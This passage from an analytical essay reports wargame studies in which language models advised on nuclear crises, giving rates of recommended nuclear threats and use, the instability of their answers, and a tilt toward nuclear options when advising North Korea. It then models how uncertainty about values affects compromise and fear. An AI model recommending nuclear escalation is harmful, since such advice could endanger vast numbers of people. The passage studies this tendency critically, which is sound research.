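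The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% to 23% of answers, and nearly all of those were threats. Gemini recommended actual nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation at all. These rates are lower than Payne's partly because they count answers instead of games. A player with a 1.9% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would have about a 26% chance of using them at least once in a 16-turn game, roughly the average length in Payne's experiment. That is still far below the 64% to 86% he found, so the back-and-forth of a crisis, or the way he set up the experiment, probably made the models more aggressive.

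The answers were also unstable. They matched across all five runs on only 43% of the escalation questions, even though only the order of the options changed between runs. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues report that another study, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. None of these rates is a fixed trait of a model, let alone an estimate of what governments would do.

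In a world of many actors, the instability of a model's advice matters more than its average tendencies. If ten governments took advice from the same model, they would share its general tendencies and could share its blind spots. They might still receive different recommendations in the same crisis, so their actions could be as hard to predict as if each had a different adviser.

### Open values, compromise and fear

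None of these experiments varied how settled the players' values were, so the effect of openness remains a matter of theory. For example, two blocs with rival moral views could divide the world's resources equally or fight a war that has a 20% chance of destroying everything. If the war doesn't destroy everything, the stronger bloc has a 75% chance of winning. If that bloc is certain its values are right, it fights, because fighting is worth 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6, and an equal division is worth 0.5.

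Now suppose the stronger bloc is only 60% confident in its own values and gives the other side's values the remaining 40%. Dividing the resources is still worth 0.5, because half of them will go to the right values either way, but the value of fighting falls to 0.44. On these numbers, the bloc should fight only if it is more than 75% sure that it is right. Compromise insures the bloc against being wrong about its values, which is a reason for peace even if it expects to win.

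Rivals who are convinced of their values can also have good reasons to compromise, as they would here if they were equally strong. History only loosely supports the idea that conviction causes wars. Europe's wars of religion seem to fit, but in the Thirty Years' War Catholic France sided with Protestant Sweden against the Catholic Habsburgs. Rulers with firm beliefs often fought over power rather than over those beliefs.

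Unsettled values can also make rivals fear each other. In the earlier race between two sides, restraint was the better choice if the rival was more than 60% likely to hold back, assuming that being left behind was worth 0. If each side fears that the other might later adopt monstrous aims, being left behind might be worth −10 instead, and restraint then requires 87% confidence that the rival will hold back. The threshold rises only because each side is less sure what the other will want, even though neither has become more hostile or more certain of its own values.

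Governments could reduce this fear by agreeing to inspections and a few rules of conduct while leaving their values unsettled. But during a long reflection, their successors would have centuries in which to break these agreements. If ten governments each had a 0.1% chance a year of turning to conquest, the chance that at least one did so within 300 years would be 95%, and the others would need defences that still worked whenever that happened.
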